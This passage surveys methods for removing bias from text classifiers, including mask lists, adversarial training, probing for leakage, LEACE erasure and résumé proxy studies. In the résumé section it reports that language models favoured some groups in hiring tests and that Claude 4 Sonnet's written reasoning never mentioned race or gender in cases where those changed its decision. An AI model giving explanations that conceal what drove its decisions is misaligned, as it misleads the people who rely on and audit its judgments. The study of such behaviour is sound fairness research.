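CivilComments annotations cover eight identities: male, female, LGBTQ, Christian, Muslim, other religions, Black and white. When Ravuru and Srivastava ranked single tokens by PMI with the toxic label, the top ten were all insults, and none named any of the eight groups. UNMASK's ten patterns included words for every group except male and female, although GPT-4o never saw the identity labels.

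Masking a short list from the top of the PMI ranking would thus hide the best evidence of toxicity and leave the group names in place. This is partly because the list is so short. Ramponi and Tonelli's annotators found 40 spurious identity tokens in their top 200, so a PMI ranking can be useful to people who read further down.

To compare the lists, Ravuru and Srivastava used them to correct BERT. They did not mask anything. Instead, they retrained the prediction layer on a sample in which comments with and without each pattern were equally common under each label. They then measured accuracy separately for toxic and harmless comments about each identity, which makes 16 groups, and reported the lowest of the 16 figures:

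| Source of the patterns | Accuracy in the worst group (%) | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 59.0 ± 1.3 | 92.6 |
| Ten tokens with the highest PMI | 64.8 ± 6.9 | 90.4 |
| High-PMI tokens that passed UNMASK's statistical tests | 68.2 ± 0.9 | 90.5 |
| GPT-4o's proposals without any tests | 65.1 ± 4.2 | 89.7 |
| UNMASK | 71.8 ± 1.9 | 91.0 |

(The ranges are standard deviations over three training runs.)

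UNMASK did best at 71.8 per cent, close to the 70.1 per cent that Kirichenko and colleagues achieved with groups labelled by people. The statistical tests seem to matter as much as the language model does, since untested proposals did little better than raw PMI. The 71.8 per cent uses only nine of UNMASK's ten patterns, because one failed a stricter version of the editing test. With all ten, UNMASK scored 70.7 ± 2.8, which is not clearly better than the 68.2 for tested single tokens.

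The order reversed with another correction method, a product of experts. Accuracy in the worst group was 66.0 per cent with UNMASK's patterns and 69.3 per cent with the ten insults. In this method, a small model predicts the label from the listed patterns alone, and training combines its predictions with those of the main classifier, so the main classifier reduces the training loss less by learning the same patterns.

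The reversal reflects the trade-off already described between accuracy on harmless comments and accuracy on toxic comments about the eight groups. Compared with the average for the other three lists, UNMASK's patterns raised accuracy on harmless comments by 0.1 to 6.1 points and lowered it on toxic comments by 0.9 to 5.9 points. Averaged over the 16 groups, the four lists were within 0.6 points of one another, and the uncorrected classifier was in the same range. A list that names more of the groups can therefore make a classifier miss more of the abuse aimed at them. Whether such a list is better depends on how serious each kind of error is and on the method that uses the list.

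The search also has limits. When Ravuru and Srivastava replaced GPT-4o with an open model, gpt-oss-120b, about eight of the top ten patterns for language inference stayed the same. The search also can't find patterns of topic or style, because they can't be written as a simple true-or-false test on the text.

### Letting the network choose the words

Attribution-guided masking, which penalizes the most influential tokens in each training text, needs no fixed list. Harkare and colleagues tested it on film reviews from IMDb, product reviews from Amazon, hotel reviews and tweets. They trained RoBERTa on three of the four sources and tested it on the fourth. The table shows the difference between F1 on the training sources and F1 on the new one, averaged over eight runs:

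| New source | Gradient reversal | Invariant risk minimization | Attribution-guided masking | Same method with random tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | 0.018 | 0.024 | 0.013 | 0.016 |
| Amazon | 0.025 | 0.034 | 0.019 | 0.018 |
| Hotels | 0.021 | 0.017 | 0.032 | 0.033 |
| Tweets | 0.264 | 0.238 | 0.244 | 0.261 |

(Invariant risk minimization looks for a classifier that is the best one for every training source at once. The attribution-guided column shows the simplest version of the method, while the random version also includes a second penalty.)

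If the method identified the misleading tokens, it should clearly beat a random choice. But the two columns differ by at most 0.003 on the three kinds of reviews, and even on tweets the difference is smaller than the standard deviation between runs. A smaller gap is also no advantage on Amazon, because the classifiers scored higher on the new source than on the training sources.

The comparison lacks a RoBERTa model trained on the same three sources without any correction. Harkare and colleagues did train uncorrected models on one source at a time. One of these, a BERT model trained on Amazon reviews, had an F1 of 0.720 on tweets, higher than the 0.706 for attribution-guided masking with three sources. We know only in hindsight that Amazon was the best source, but the result makes it doubtful that the penalty helped much on tweets.

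Gradient reversal had an F1 of 0.688 on tweets. Tweets were the held-out source, so its adversary saw none in training. This rules out the explanation Harkare and colleagues suggest for the score, that the adversary could tell tweets from reviews too easily by superficial signs such as length.

Li and colleagues' objection to hard masking also applies here, because the most influential tokens may be real evidence. Harkare and colleagues show examples in which the penalty reduced the influence of user names, numbers and slang, but it also flattened influence across the whole text.

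They had first tried to use influence to predict how well a classifier would transfer. They measured how much the influence of each word changed between two sources and compared this with the loss of F1 for 12 pairs of sources. The correlation was 0.21, 0.01 or 0.04, depending on the formula. Words that occur in both sources are mostly general ones like "great" and "terrible", whose influence hardly changes. The words that hurt transfer tend to occur in only one source, so their influence can't be compared between the two.

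### Biographies without "she"

Even a list of exactly the right words may not be enough, because other parts of the text can act as proxies, revealing the same information. Proxies include the spellings and grammar of African American English, as well as unlisted identity terms. Masking 35 terms hardly changed how Garg and colleagues' classifier treated identity terms that weren't on the list.

De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019), in *Bias in Bios*, measured the gender bias that remains in classifiers after the obvious words for gender are removed. They collected 397,340 online biographies of people in 28 occupations and trained classifiers to predict each person's occupation, leaving out the first sentence of each biography because it states the occupation. They trained each classifier twice, once on all the remaining text and once without the person's first name and 11 words such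 as "she", "his" and "mr".

With these words included, a classifier based on word counts recognized 71 per cent of male surgeons but only 54.5 per cent of female surgeons. Women made up 14.6 per cent of the surgeons in the test set. Their share of the surgeons whom the classifier recognized was

(0.146 × 0.545) / (0.146 × 0.545 + 0.854 × 0.71) = 0.116

or 11.6 per cent. A recruiter who used the classifier to find surgeons would therefore see even fewer women than the profession contains.

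Deleting the gender words made the gaps between men and women smaller and left overall accuracy about the same, which is a good result for such a simple remedy. But some gaps remained large, and they still followed the make-up of each occupation. These are the correlations between the share of women in an occupation and women's advantage in being recognized:

| Classifier | Gender words included | Gender words deleted |
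|---|---|---|
| Word counts | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| Averaged word vectors | 0.86 | 0.71 |
| Recurrent network | 0.82 | 0.74 |

De-Arteaga and colleagues tested whether the shortened texts still revealed gender by training new classifiers to predict it. They used 1,000 men and 1,000 women from each of 21 occupations, so occupation alone could not help predict gender. Accuracy was 65.5 per cent with word counts and 68.2 per cent with a recurrent network, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

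The gender classifier's attention was highest on "women", "husband", "mother", "woman" and "female". These words would be easy to add to the list, so part of the leakage comes from the list being too short. But De-Arteaga and colleagues plotted every word in the vocabulary by its link to gender, and too many words were linked to gender for deleting them all to be feasible. Some of the differences in wording may also be real evidence about a person's work, for instance if men and women in the same occupation tend to specialize in different things.

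The occupation classifier gave more attention to "women" after training without the gender words than after training with them. Attention is an imperfect measure of what a network uses, but the shift resembles what happened to "governor" when "mandate" was no longer in the training data.

Masking a word only during training can increase the attention weight a network gives it later. When De-Arteaga and colleagues tested the retrained network on biographies that still contained "she", it gave the word much more weight than the network that had seen it in training. This is probably because the retrained network started with a pretrained vector for "she".

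### Rewriting reference letters

Adding words to a list gives diminishing returns when the clues are matters of tone. He, Majumder and McAuley (2021), in *Detect and Perturb*, worked with 29,170 reference letters for applicants to a computer science programme. They compared several ways of hiding an applicant's gender or nationality while keeping the rest of the letter. These are the percentages of cases in which a BERT classifier still predicted the attribute correctly:

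| Treatment | Gender (two classes) | Nationality (four classes) |
|---|---|---|
| Original text | 92.5 | 74.9 |
| Words replaced by rule, such as "she" with "they" | 74.0 | 74.7 |
| Rewriting by a network trained with gradient reversal | 92.0 | 70.9 |
| Influential words masked, then filled in by a language model | 75.5 | 64.2 |
| The same, with the language model steered towards neutral wording | 51.6 | 52.4 |

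The rules removed much of the information about gender but almost none about nationality, which has few obvious words to replace. In one letter, the rules changed "this lovely girl" to "this lovely person", but "lovely" still suggested a woman. Masking "lovely" as well doesn't solve the problem if a model then has to replace the masked words, because its replacements can also suggest a gender. The unsteered language model turned the applicant into a "young man".

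Steering worked much better in this test, but the classifier had learned from the original letters, and one trained on the rewritten letters might detect clues that it missed. Gradient reversal did badly, although here it had to help produce a whole new sentence, which is harder than helping to predict a label.

### Résumés without names

Large language models make proxies a more practical concern because they can connect a hobby or a college with a group without being trained on the task. In Uluslu and colleagues' essays, redacting names left proxies such as a remark on espresso in place. Several recent studies have run similar tests on hiring, where removing names is common.

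In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) wrote a résumé without a name for each of 100 jobs in Singapore. They made 40 versions of each résumé, changing only a final section on languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies to suggest a Chinese, Malay, Indian or Caucasian man or woman. For example, "English, Malay, Jawi" suggested a Malay candidate, and "Building custom PCs" suggested a man.

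Language models could infer the intended group almost perfectly, with F1 scores of at least 0.925 for ethnicity and 0.911 for gender. For one of them, Gemini 3 Flash, Tan and colleagues removed the clues one type at a time:

| Clues left in the résumé | F1, ethnicity | F1, gender |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.130 | 0.472 |
| Languages | 0.97–0.99 | 0.474 |
| Languages and activities | 0.97–0.99 | 0.774 |
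| Languages, activities and volunteering | 0.97–0.99 | 0.861 |
| All four | 0.972 | 0.980 |

Inferring ethnicity depended on a single line about the languages a candidate speaks. That line would be easy to mask, but an employer may have good reasons to want it. Inferring gender depended on a combination of weaker clues, so masking any one of them would have left most of the information in place.

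The clues also affected decisions. Tan and colleagues had 18 models compare each version with a résumé that lacked the extra section. On average, the win rates of the most and least successful groups differed by 6.5 percentage points. Chance alone would produce some difference between the highest and lowest of eight groups, but the models also tended to agree on the order, with Chinese men usually first. When the stated language was the only difference, the Chinese-associated version won most often in all four models tested. The average difference rose to 7.2 points when the models were asked to explain their decisions first.

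These figures do not measure rates of discrimination in real hiring. Tan and colleagues deliberately chose stereotypical clues, and their human volunteers also identified the groups almost perfectly. Real résumés usually contain fewer and subtler clues.

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) removed identifying details from real résumés and added membership of a college alumni network as the only clue to race. The college was Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black, or Georgetown or Emory, where most students are white. The prompts described the employer, Meta, and told the models not to discriminate. Four open models still favoured candidates linked to the historically Black colleges. Across this test and another that signalled race through names, interview rates differed by up to 7.6 percentage points.

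The direction is the opposite of what many people would expect, and it differs from the preference for Chinese and Caucasian men in Singapore. Someone drawing up a mask list can't assume they know which group a proxy will help. They couldn't have learned this from the models' explanations either. In a related test with names, Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the apparent race or gender changed. Its written reasoning did not mention race or gender in any of these cases.

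Their remedy left the text alone and edited the model's internal vectors. They used a separate set of synthetic examples to find the direction u in which the average vectors for two groups differed. The midpoint between the groups along that direction is b. The edit replaces each vector v with

v′ = v − (⟨v, u⟩ − b)u

where ⟨v, u⟩ is v's position along the direction. If the two groups' averages are at positions 1 and 3, the edit moves every vector to position 2 and leaves the rest of it unchanged.

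The differences in interview rates usually fell below 2.5 points, while scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points. The directions came from examples with names and explicit mentions of race and gender, but the edit also worked on the colleges. This is evidence that the models had been responding to race and not only to the prestige of a college. The result also supports the main argument for changing a network instead of its input, because nobody had to list the colleges.

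### Masking after the name has done its work

The timing of the masking also matters. Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*, had language models write German résumés from 30 anonymous job profiles, each combined with 40 names. The names were split evenly between male and female, and between German and Turkish. Résumés for the same profile described the same qualifications and differed only in the name given to the model.

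They then removed the names and personal details and made the job titles neutral, for example by changing "Beraterin" (a female consultant) to "Berater" and replacing "Kaufmann" and "Kauffrau" (salesman and saleswoman) with one shared form. A logistic regression on word frequencies still reliably predicted whether the removed name was male or female, for résumés written by GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and three sizes of Qwen 3. Ethnicity was much harder to predict.

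The remaining clues were small differences in how often the models chose one neutral word over another with the same meaning. No reader would think to put such words on a list. The profiles contained no information about gender, so the clues could only have come from the name. A simpler remedy in this case would have been to withhold the name from the models instead of removing it afterwards.

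## Whether adversarial training removes a bias or hides it

Supporters of adversarial training expect it to remove proxies that no word list could capture, such as the choice between neutral synonyms in the German résumés. During training, the only sign of success is that the adversary can no longer predict the attribute. Elazar and Goldberg tested whether that sign is reliable.

### An adversary at chance

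The researchers trained classifiers on tweets for two tasks that have no inherent link to a tweet's author. The sentiment task was to predict whether a tweet had contained a positive or a negative emoji, and the mention detection task was to predict whether it had addressed another user. The researchers removed the emojis and names beforehand. They had about 160,000 training tweets for each attribute and 10,000 development tweets for testing. Each set was balanced, so guessing would give 50 per cent accuracy for every label and attribute.

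The researchers trained a small recurrent network as the encoder, using gradient reversal. To measure leakage afterwards, they trained an attacker, a new network of the same design as the adversary, on the encoder's vectors. They used the same training tweets and the same test for the attacker as for the adversary.

For sentiment and race, the adversary's accuracy after 50 passes through the data was 49.0 per cent, which looks like complete success. The attacker's was 56.0 per cent. With 10,000 tweets, the standard error is about half a point, so chance cannot explain the difference. The other combinations gave similar results:

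| Task and attribute | Task accuracy, ordinary | Task accuracy, adversarial | Attacker, ordinary | Attacker, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 67.4 | 64.7 | 64.5 | 56.0 |
| Mentions, race | 81.2 | 81.5 | 71.5 | 63.1 |
| Mentions, gender | 77.5 | 75.6 | 60.1 | 58.5 |
| Mentions, age | 74.7 | 72.5 | 59.4 | 57.3 |

Adversarial training removed 59 per cent of the attacker's advantage over guessing in the first row, but only 16 per cent for gender. One likely reason for the gap between adversary and attacker is that the adversary had to keep up with an encoder that changed at every step, while the attacker worked against a fixed one.

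Elazar and Goldberg considered whether adversarial training had hidden the attribute only in the tweets used for training. Attackers could still recover it even from those tweets. When trained on 90 per cent of them and tested on the rest, the attackers were between 58.1 and 64.3 per cent accurate. On 166,000 new tweets, the attacker for sentiment and race reached 59.7 per cent, higher than on the development set.

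### Larger adversaries and more of them

An obvious response is to make the adversary stronger. Elazar and Goldberg enlarged its hidden layer from 300 units to as many as 8,000, varied λ, and trained up to five adversaries at once. These are the attacker's lowest accuracies for each kind of change:

| Change | Sentiment, race | Mentions, gender | Mentions, age |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.0 | 58.5 | 57.3 |
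| Larger hidden layer | 56.2 | 55.4 | 54.3 |
| Different λ | 56.8 | 54.9 | 53.2 |
| Several adversaries | 54.8 | 54.1 | 55.7 |

No change worked best for all three attributes, and combining the changes did not help. The changes also look better in the table than they should, because the best setting was chosen after the test. With the setting that gave the lowest figure, 53.2 per cent, task accuracy fell to 69.0 per cent.

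The problem was worse when race and sentiment went together in the training data, as they might in a real dataset. Without an adversary, the attacker's accuracy was 73.5 per cent. One standard adversary lowered it to 60.6 per cent and five lowered it to 58.6, but every larger adversary did worse than the standard one, with results from 63.8 to 69.4. (The attacker still trained and tested on balanced tweets, so it could not succeed just by detecting sentiment.)

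Elazar and Goldberg swapped parts between a leaky encoder and a well-guarded one to find the source of the leak. Leaky word vectors with a guarded recurrent network gave the attacker 59.3 per cent accuracy, while the reverse combination gave it 67.8 per cent. Most of the leakage therefore came from how the network combined words, which gives some support to the view that bias lies outside single words. Rare words also contributed, since tweets that attackers consistently identified contained rarer words than tweets on which their predictions were close to random. Perhaps those words appeared too seldom in training for the encoder to unlearn them.

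They advise against relying on adversarial training to remove a sensitive attribute from an encoder, and against ever accepting the adversary's own accuracy as evidence that this has worked. Anyone who uses the method should train a separate attacker and preferably test it on unseen data.

### Testing the attacker on other people's tweets

A year later, Elazar joined a team that questioned part of this result. Barrett, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited*, repeated the gender and age experiments and then tested the attackers on text from other sources:

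| Test text | Age, ordinary | Age, adversarial | Gender, ordinary | Gender, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out tweets, same collection | 67.9 | 53.5 | 56.8 | 53.7 |
| Tweets by 100 other people | – | – | 50.9 | 52.6 |
| Another set of tweets | – | – | 51.6 | 50.7 |
| Blogs | 50.6 | 55.1 | 50.9 | 50.0 |
| Hotel reviews | 51.0 | 50.3 | 50.4 | 49.3 |
| Other social media | 50.3 | 50.2 | 50.3 | 48.3 |

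Most of the leakage disappeared, even for the encoder trained without an adversary. Barrett and colleagues conclude that the attackers had learned accidental patterns in one collection of tweets, and that these patterns would not bias decisions about new text. The original collection had only 436 authors, so a few people's habits could easily look like signs of age or gender.

Two results are possible exceptions, because after adversarial training the attacker still reached 55.1 per cent for age on blogs and 52.6 per cent for gender on 49,600 tweets by 100 other people. The second result would be very unlikely to arise by chance if the tweets were independent, but many share an author.

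Barrett and colleagues did not retest race, where the case for real leakage is stronger. The race data came from a much larger pool of 2.8 million users, and the attacker did better on new tweets than on the original test. Both studies support testing for leakage on text from people whose writing was not used in training.

### Information that is present but unused

Even real leakage does not show that a classifier's decisions are biased, because the prediction layer may give the leaked information no weight. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) make this objection to Elazar and Goldberg's test in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*. Ravuru and Srivastava draw a similar distinction between a pattern in the data and a pattern the classifier uses.

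In Elazar and Goldberg's experiments, task accuracy rose from 67.4 to 79.5 per cent when the data were unbalanced so that race predicted sentiment. The classifier had probably begun to infer sentiment from race or from the language associated with it. The attacker's accuracy alone could not have shown this.

The inference is safer in the other direction. If no network can recover race from the vector, the classifier must flag the same share of tweets from each group. Elazar and Goldberg also try to prove that the error rates must be equal when the data is balanced, but that step of the proof fails. An encoder could output the correct sentiment for white authors and a coin toss for Black authors. If half of each group's tweets are positive, the output is positive half the time for both groups and reveals nothing about race. But the classifier is right every time for white authors and only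 half the time for Black authors.

Measuring use requires looking at decisions. Where an attribute lies in a few words, a researcher can swap the words and see whether the output changes. Dialect is harder to swap, so Kumar, Tan and Sharma propose a spuriousness score based on accuracy in the groups where the usual correlation is reversed:

ψ = |1 − A/A*|

A is the classifier's accuracy on those groups, such as calm sentences about mandates and angry sentences about other topics. A* is the accuracy of a classifier trained on data in which the attribute never varies, so it cannot learn the shortcut. If A is 60 per cent and A* is 80 per cent, the score is 0.25. A score of zero means the classifier does as well as the one without the shortcut.

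### The cost of complete removal

Suppose adversarial training did succeed completely. If the attribute and the label are correlated, the classifier would then have to make mistakes. Let π₀ and π₁ be the shares of angry sentences in two groups, and let r be the share that the classifier labels angry, which must be the same in both. The error rate in a group cannot be lower than the distance between its π and r. The two error rates therefore satisfy

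e₀ + e₁ ≥ |π₀ − π₁|

In the worked example, 60 per cent of the sentences with "mandate" are angry, compared with 12 per cent of the rest, so the error rates for the two groups must add up to at least 48 percentage points. A classifier that labels 17 per cent of each group angry must get at least 43 per cent of the mandate sentences wrong. Masking does not impose this minimum, because a classifier with "mandate" removed from its input may still detect more insults in the sentences that contained the word, and correctly label more of them angry.

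In *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026) use this bound to argue that removing demographic information can create bias. They tested the argument on tables of personal data and chest X-rays, not text. Most well-known removal methods left much of the information in place, so for the tables they used a more effective one based on a type of network called a normalizing flow. On Adult, a dataset for predicting income, removal lowered AUC from 0.89 to 0.79 and raised a measure of the difference in error rates between groups from 0.28 to 0.40. On the Dutch dataset, AUC fell from 0.90 to 0.71 and the error-rate measure rose from 0.05 to 0.31.

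Parikh and colleagues suspect that earlier studies reported benefits from adversarial training partly because it had failed to remove the attribute. If so, incomplete removal may be preferable, which fits Mowery's argument for a smaller λ.

Their alternative is to hide the attribute only among examples with the same label. For anger, the encoder would have to give angry sentences about mandates vectors similar to those of other angry sentences, and do the same for calm ones, but it could still produce "angry" vectors more often for sentences about mandates. On Adult, this lowered the difference in error rates to 0.08 with an AUC of 0.86, but on a dataset about communities and crime, the difference was 0.28, compared with 0.20 for ordinary training.

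The bound also assumes that the labels are correct. If annotators label harmless tweets as abusive because of the dialect they are written in, some of the "errors" that removal causes actually correct the annotators' mistakes. The argument is therefore stronger for a topic that actually makes people angry than for a dialect that annotators misjudge.

### Removing the wrong direction

Kumar, Tan and Sharma identify a more basic problem. Removal methods use a second classifier to locate the attribute, but that classifier may rely on features of the main task instead of the attribute's own. They prove that this can happen even when those features of the attribute are enough to predict it perfectly.

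A small example shows how. Suppose an encoder gives each sentence a pair of numbers, one for anger and one for whether it is about government rules:

| Sentence | Original vector | After projection |
|---|---|---|
| Angry, about rules | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |
| Calm, about rules | (−1, 3) | (−2, 2) |
| Angry, about something else | (1, −3) | (2, −2) |
| Calm, about something else | (−1, −1) | (0, 0) |

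The sign of the second number always reveals the topic. A classifier that uses only this number has a margin of 1, where the margin is the distance from its boundary to the nearest sentence. The sum of the two numbers also predicts the topic perfectly, with a margin of √2, or about 1.41. Training that maximizes the margin will therefore produce a classifier that uses the sum, with half its weight on anger.

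Iterative null-space projection, a common removal method, deletes the direction that such a classifier finds and then repeats the process. Here the first step turns (a, t) into ((a − t)/2, (t − a)/2). An anger classifier that reads only the first number ignored the topic before this step, but now its score depends on the topic. It also gives the first and last sentences the same score, though one is angry and the other calm. A classifier can still identify the topic of the other two sentences from the new numbers, so the method takes a second step, which reduces every vector to zero.

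Adversarial training can fail for a related reason. Under similar assumptions, Kumar, Tan and Sharma prove that an encoder can keep some information about the attribute and still leave the adversary no more accurate than a clean encoder would, while giving the main classifier a wider margin. Training will then favor that encoder over the clean one.

The proofs assume a fixed encoder with linear layers on top, but the RoBERTa experiments do not. The tasks were recognising contradictions without relying on negation words, detecting mentions without relying on gender, and judging sentiment without relying on race. The researchers started from classifiers that had never learned these shortcuts, so a good removal method should have left them unchanged. When the shortcut feature was correlated with the label in the data, repeated projection reduced the contradiction classifier to guessing and the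 two tweet classifiers to below 60 per cent accuracy.

Stopping adversarial training early did not solve the problem. In a synthetic task, the original classifier ignored the unwanted attribute, but by the time accuracy began to fall during adversarial training, changing that attribute shifted the classifier's probability by about 25 percentage points.

Adversarial training did less damage, but it lowered the spuriousness score for negation without bringing it near zero and made no significant difference on the tweets. It also made a clean contradiction classifier start using negation. These results are a stronger criticism than leakage because the score measures the classifier's accuracy, not just the contents of its vectors. Kumar, Tan and Sharma recommend checking that a removal method does not make a clean classifier start using the attribute, or using pairs of texts that differ only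 in the attribute, as Garg and colleagues do with swapped names.

### Linear erasure

*LEACE* (2023) introduced least-squares concept erasure, which removes the attribute using one formula computed from the encoder's vectors and the attribute labels. It does not need adversarial training or a classifier to search for the attribute. It guarantees that no linear classifier can recover the attribute from the data used to compute the formula.

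The guarantee depends on the fact that linear classifiers can do no better than guessing if and only if every group has the same average vector. Equal averages are enough because, for any linear classifier and any convex loss, such as cross-entropy, the classifier's average loss on a group is at least its loss on the group's average vector. If all the groups share that average, the classifier cannot beat one that gives the same answer for every text.

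Many transformations make the averages equal. LEACE is the one that changes the vectors least, measured by mean squared distance:

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

Here μ is the average of the vectors, and W rescales them so that they vary equally in every direction. P picks out the directions linked to the attribute, and W⁺ reverses the rescaling.

LEACE turns both angry vectors from the four sentences above into (1, −1) and both calm ones into (−1, 1). This removes the topic without changing the anger score, because anger is equally common in both topics.

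The researchers also applied LEACE to BERT's vectors for the biographies collected by De-Arteaga and colleagues. Accuracy at predicting occupations fell from 79.3 to 77.3 per cent. The classifier recognised men's and women's occupations at different rates, and the typical gap between those rates fell from 0.198 to 0.084. The correlation between an occupation's gap and its share of women fell from 0.87 to 0.39. Deleting gender words had reduced similar correlations less, from about 0.85 to 0.73, although with different classifiers.

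Much of the gain disappeared when the researchers retrained the occupation classifier on the erased vectors. Accuracy rose to 78.1 per cent, but the gap also rose, to 0.158. This can happen because the guarantee covers only the average scores of men and women across all occupations combined, not within each occupation, such as among surgeons or nurses.

The guarantee also does not cover non-linear recovery. If sentences about rules score 1 or −1 equally often and all others score 0, both groups average 0, but squaring the score always reveals which sentences are about rules. *LEACE* conjectures that no practical method can block every non-linear attacker without damaging the vectors, unless the process that produced the data is known in detail. This matters for a deep network because its later layers are non-linear. *LEACE* therefore also proposes erasing the attribute at every layer, but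 acknowledges that a network trained under this constraint might learn to encode the attribute non-linearly.

In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how much information about a hidden attribute LEACE leaves in vectors from four image models. They used 85 pairs of attributes from celebrity photographs, such as smiling and high cheekbones, with one as the task and the other as the attribute to hide. A linear classifier fitted to the same data as the eraser had an AUC of exactly 0.5, as LEACE guarantees. Small neural networks tested on new photographs had AUCs of 0.86 to 0.90. These figures may not carry over to text, but the mathematical limit does.

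They also prove that when the attribute and the label are correlated, a linear eraser cannot hide the attribute both overall and among examples with the same label, unless it destroys the linear signal for the task. In the "mandate" example, suppose every sentence scores 1 if it is angry and 0 if it is calm, and the average is 0.60 for sentences with the word and 0.12 for sentences without it. An eraser could make the averages match by subtracting 0.48 from the score of each "mandate" sentence. An angry sentence about a mandate then scores 0.52 and a calm one −0.48. The classifier is therefore less likely to detect anger about mandates, and anyone who knows which sentences are angry can pick out the ones about mandates by their lower scores.

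The same thing happened with chest X-rays. The task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the attribute to hide was a chest tube, which doctors often use to treat one. LEACE lowered the AUC of a linear classifier from 0.907 to 0.731, and treated cases became harder to detect than untreated ones. The AUC of a small neural network fell by only 0.021, so non-linear methods could still use the information about the illness. When He, Li and colleagues erased the information about the tube separately among patients with and without the illness, the linear classifier's AUC recovered to 0.865. Attackers who knew the diagnosis detected the tube about equally well after either kind of erasure.

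### Dialect bias in larger classifiers

These problems are hard to separate in practice, as work on hate speech detection shows. In *Evaluating Simple Debiasing Techniques in RoBERTa-based Hate Speech Detection Models*, Iftimie and Zinn (2020) tested gradient reversal and the alternating method of Xia and colleagues on RoBERTa, using the tweets collected by Founta and colleagues. They wrote the study in December 2020, but it appeared online only in January 2025. Before correction, the classifier sorted tweets into four classes with 80.1 per cent accuracy, and a network could identify the dialect with 83 per cent accuracy.

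After adversarial training, the adversary's accuracy at identifying the dialect usually fell below 35 per cent, but the differences in false positives between the dialects hardly changed. If the two dialects were equally common in the test, the adversary's answers still depended on the dialect but were reversed, and swapping them would identify the dialect more than 65 per cent of the time. But the test tweets may have been mostly in white-aligned English, in which case an adversary that always chose the other dialect would also have low accuracy. Iftimie and Zinn did not train a separate attacker to recover the dialect, so it is unclear which happened.

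They then rebuilt the training set so that each class of tweet was equally common in both dialects. This lowered the ordinary classifier's accuracy to 77.7 per cent, but adversarial training now made the two dialects' error rates more alike. It did so partly by raising false positives for white-aligned English, and Okpala and colleagues later found much the same on the Davidson data. Adversarial training brought no gain when there were only two classes, harmful and harmless.

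Other training methods have had trouble with the same tweets. In *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*, Zhou and colleagues (2021) left out adversarial training because Xia and colleagues had achieved only small improvements with it. They used a method similar to a product of experts, pairing RoBERTa with a simpler model that was given only the dialect. They also tried training on the third of the tweets that were hardest for RoBERTa, and they tried correcting the labels.

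To correct labels, they had GPT-3 rewrite toxic tweets from African American English into white-aligned English. If a classifier judged the rewritten tweet harmless, they relabelled the original as harmless. This changed 954 of 8,260 labels. They measured false positives on tweets in African American English, and also the share of tweets flagged as toxic in a separate sample whose authors had stated their race:

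| Training | F1 | False positives, dialect (%) | Flagged, white authors (%) | Flagged, African American authors (%) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.3 | 16.8 | 7.2 | 12.6 | 1.74 |
| With a dialect-only model | 92.3 | 16.1 | 7.5 | 12.6 | 1.67 |
| Hardest third of tweets | 92.6 | 13.7 | 6.4 | 11.7 | 1.84 |
| Corrected labels | 91.6 | 12.7 | 6.9 | 10.6 | 1.53 |

Training on the hardest tweets reduced false positives for the dialect but increased the ratio between the two groups of authors. The dialect-only model hardly helped either. Training on a random third of the tweets, with no correction, gave a lower ratio of 1.60.

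The same kind of training did reduce reliance on swear words. When the simpler model saw only swear words, false positives on harmless tweets that contained them fell from 64.7 to 43.7 per cent. But overall accuracy also fell, from 94.2 to 89.7 per cent, and false positives on tweets that named minority groups rose from 10.2 to 14.0 per cent.

Correcting the labels did best on both measures of dialect and racial bias. The ratio came from a small sample of 12,000 tweets, and fewer than a tenth of the people in the underlying survey were African American, so the exact ranking is uncertain. GPT-3 is also a doubtful judge of the dialect, and Zhou and colleagues warn against using the method in practice. When they checked 50 of the relabelled tweets by hand, they agreed with 84 per cent of the changes. They recommend that people who speak the dialect do the labelling instead.
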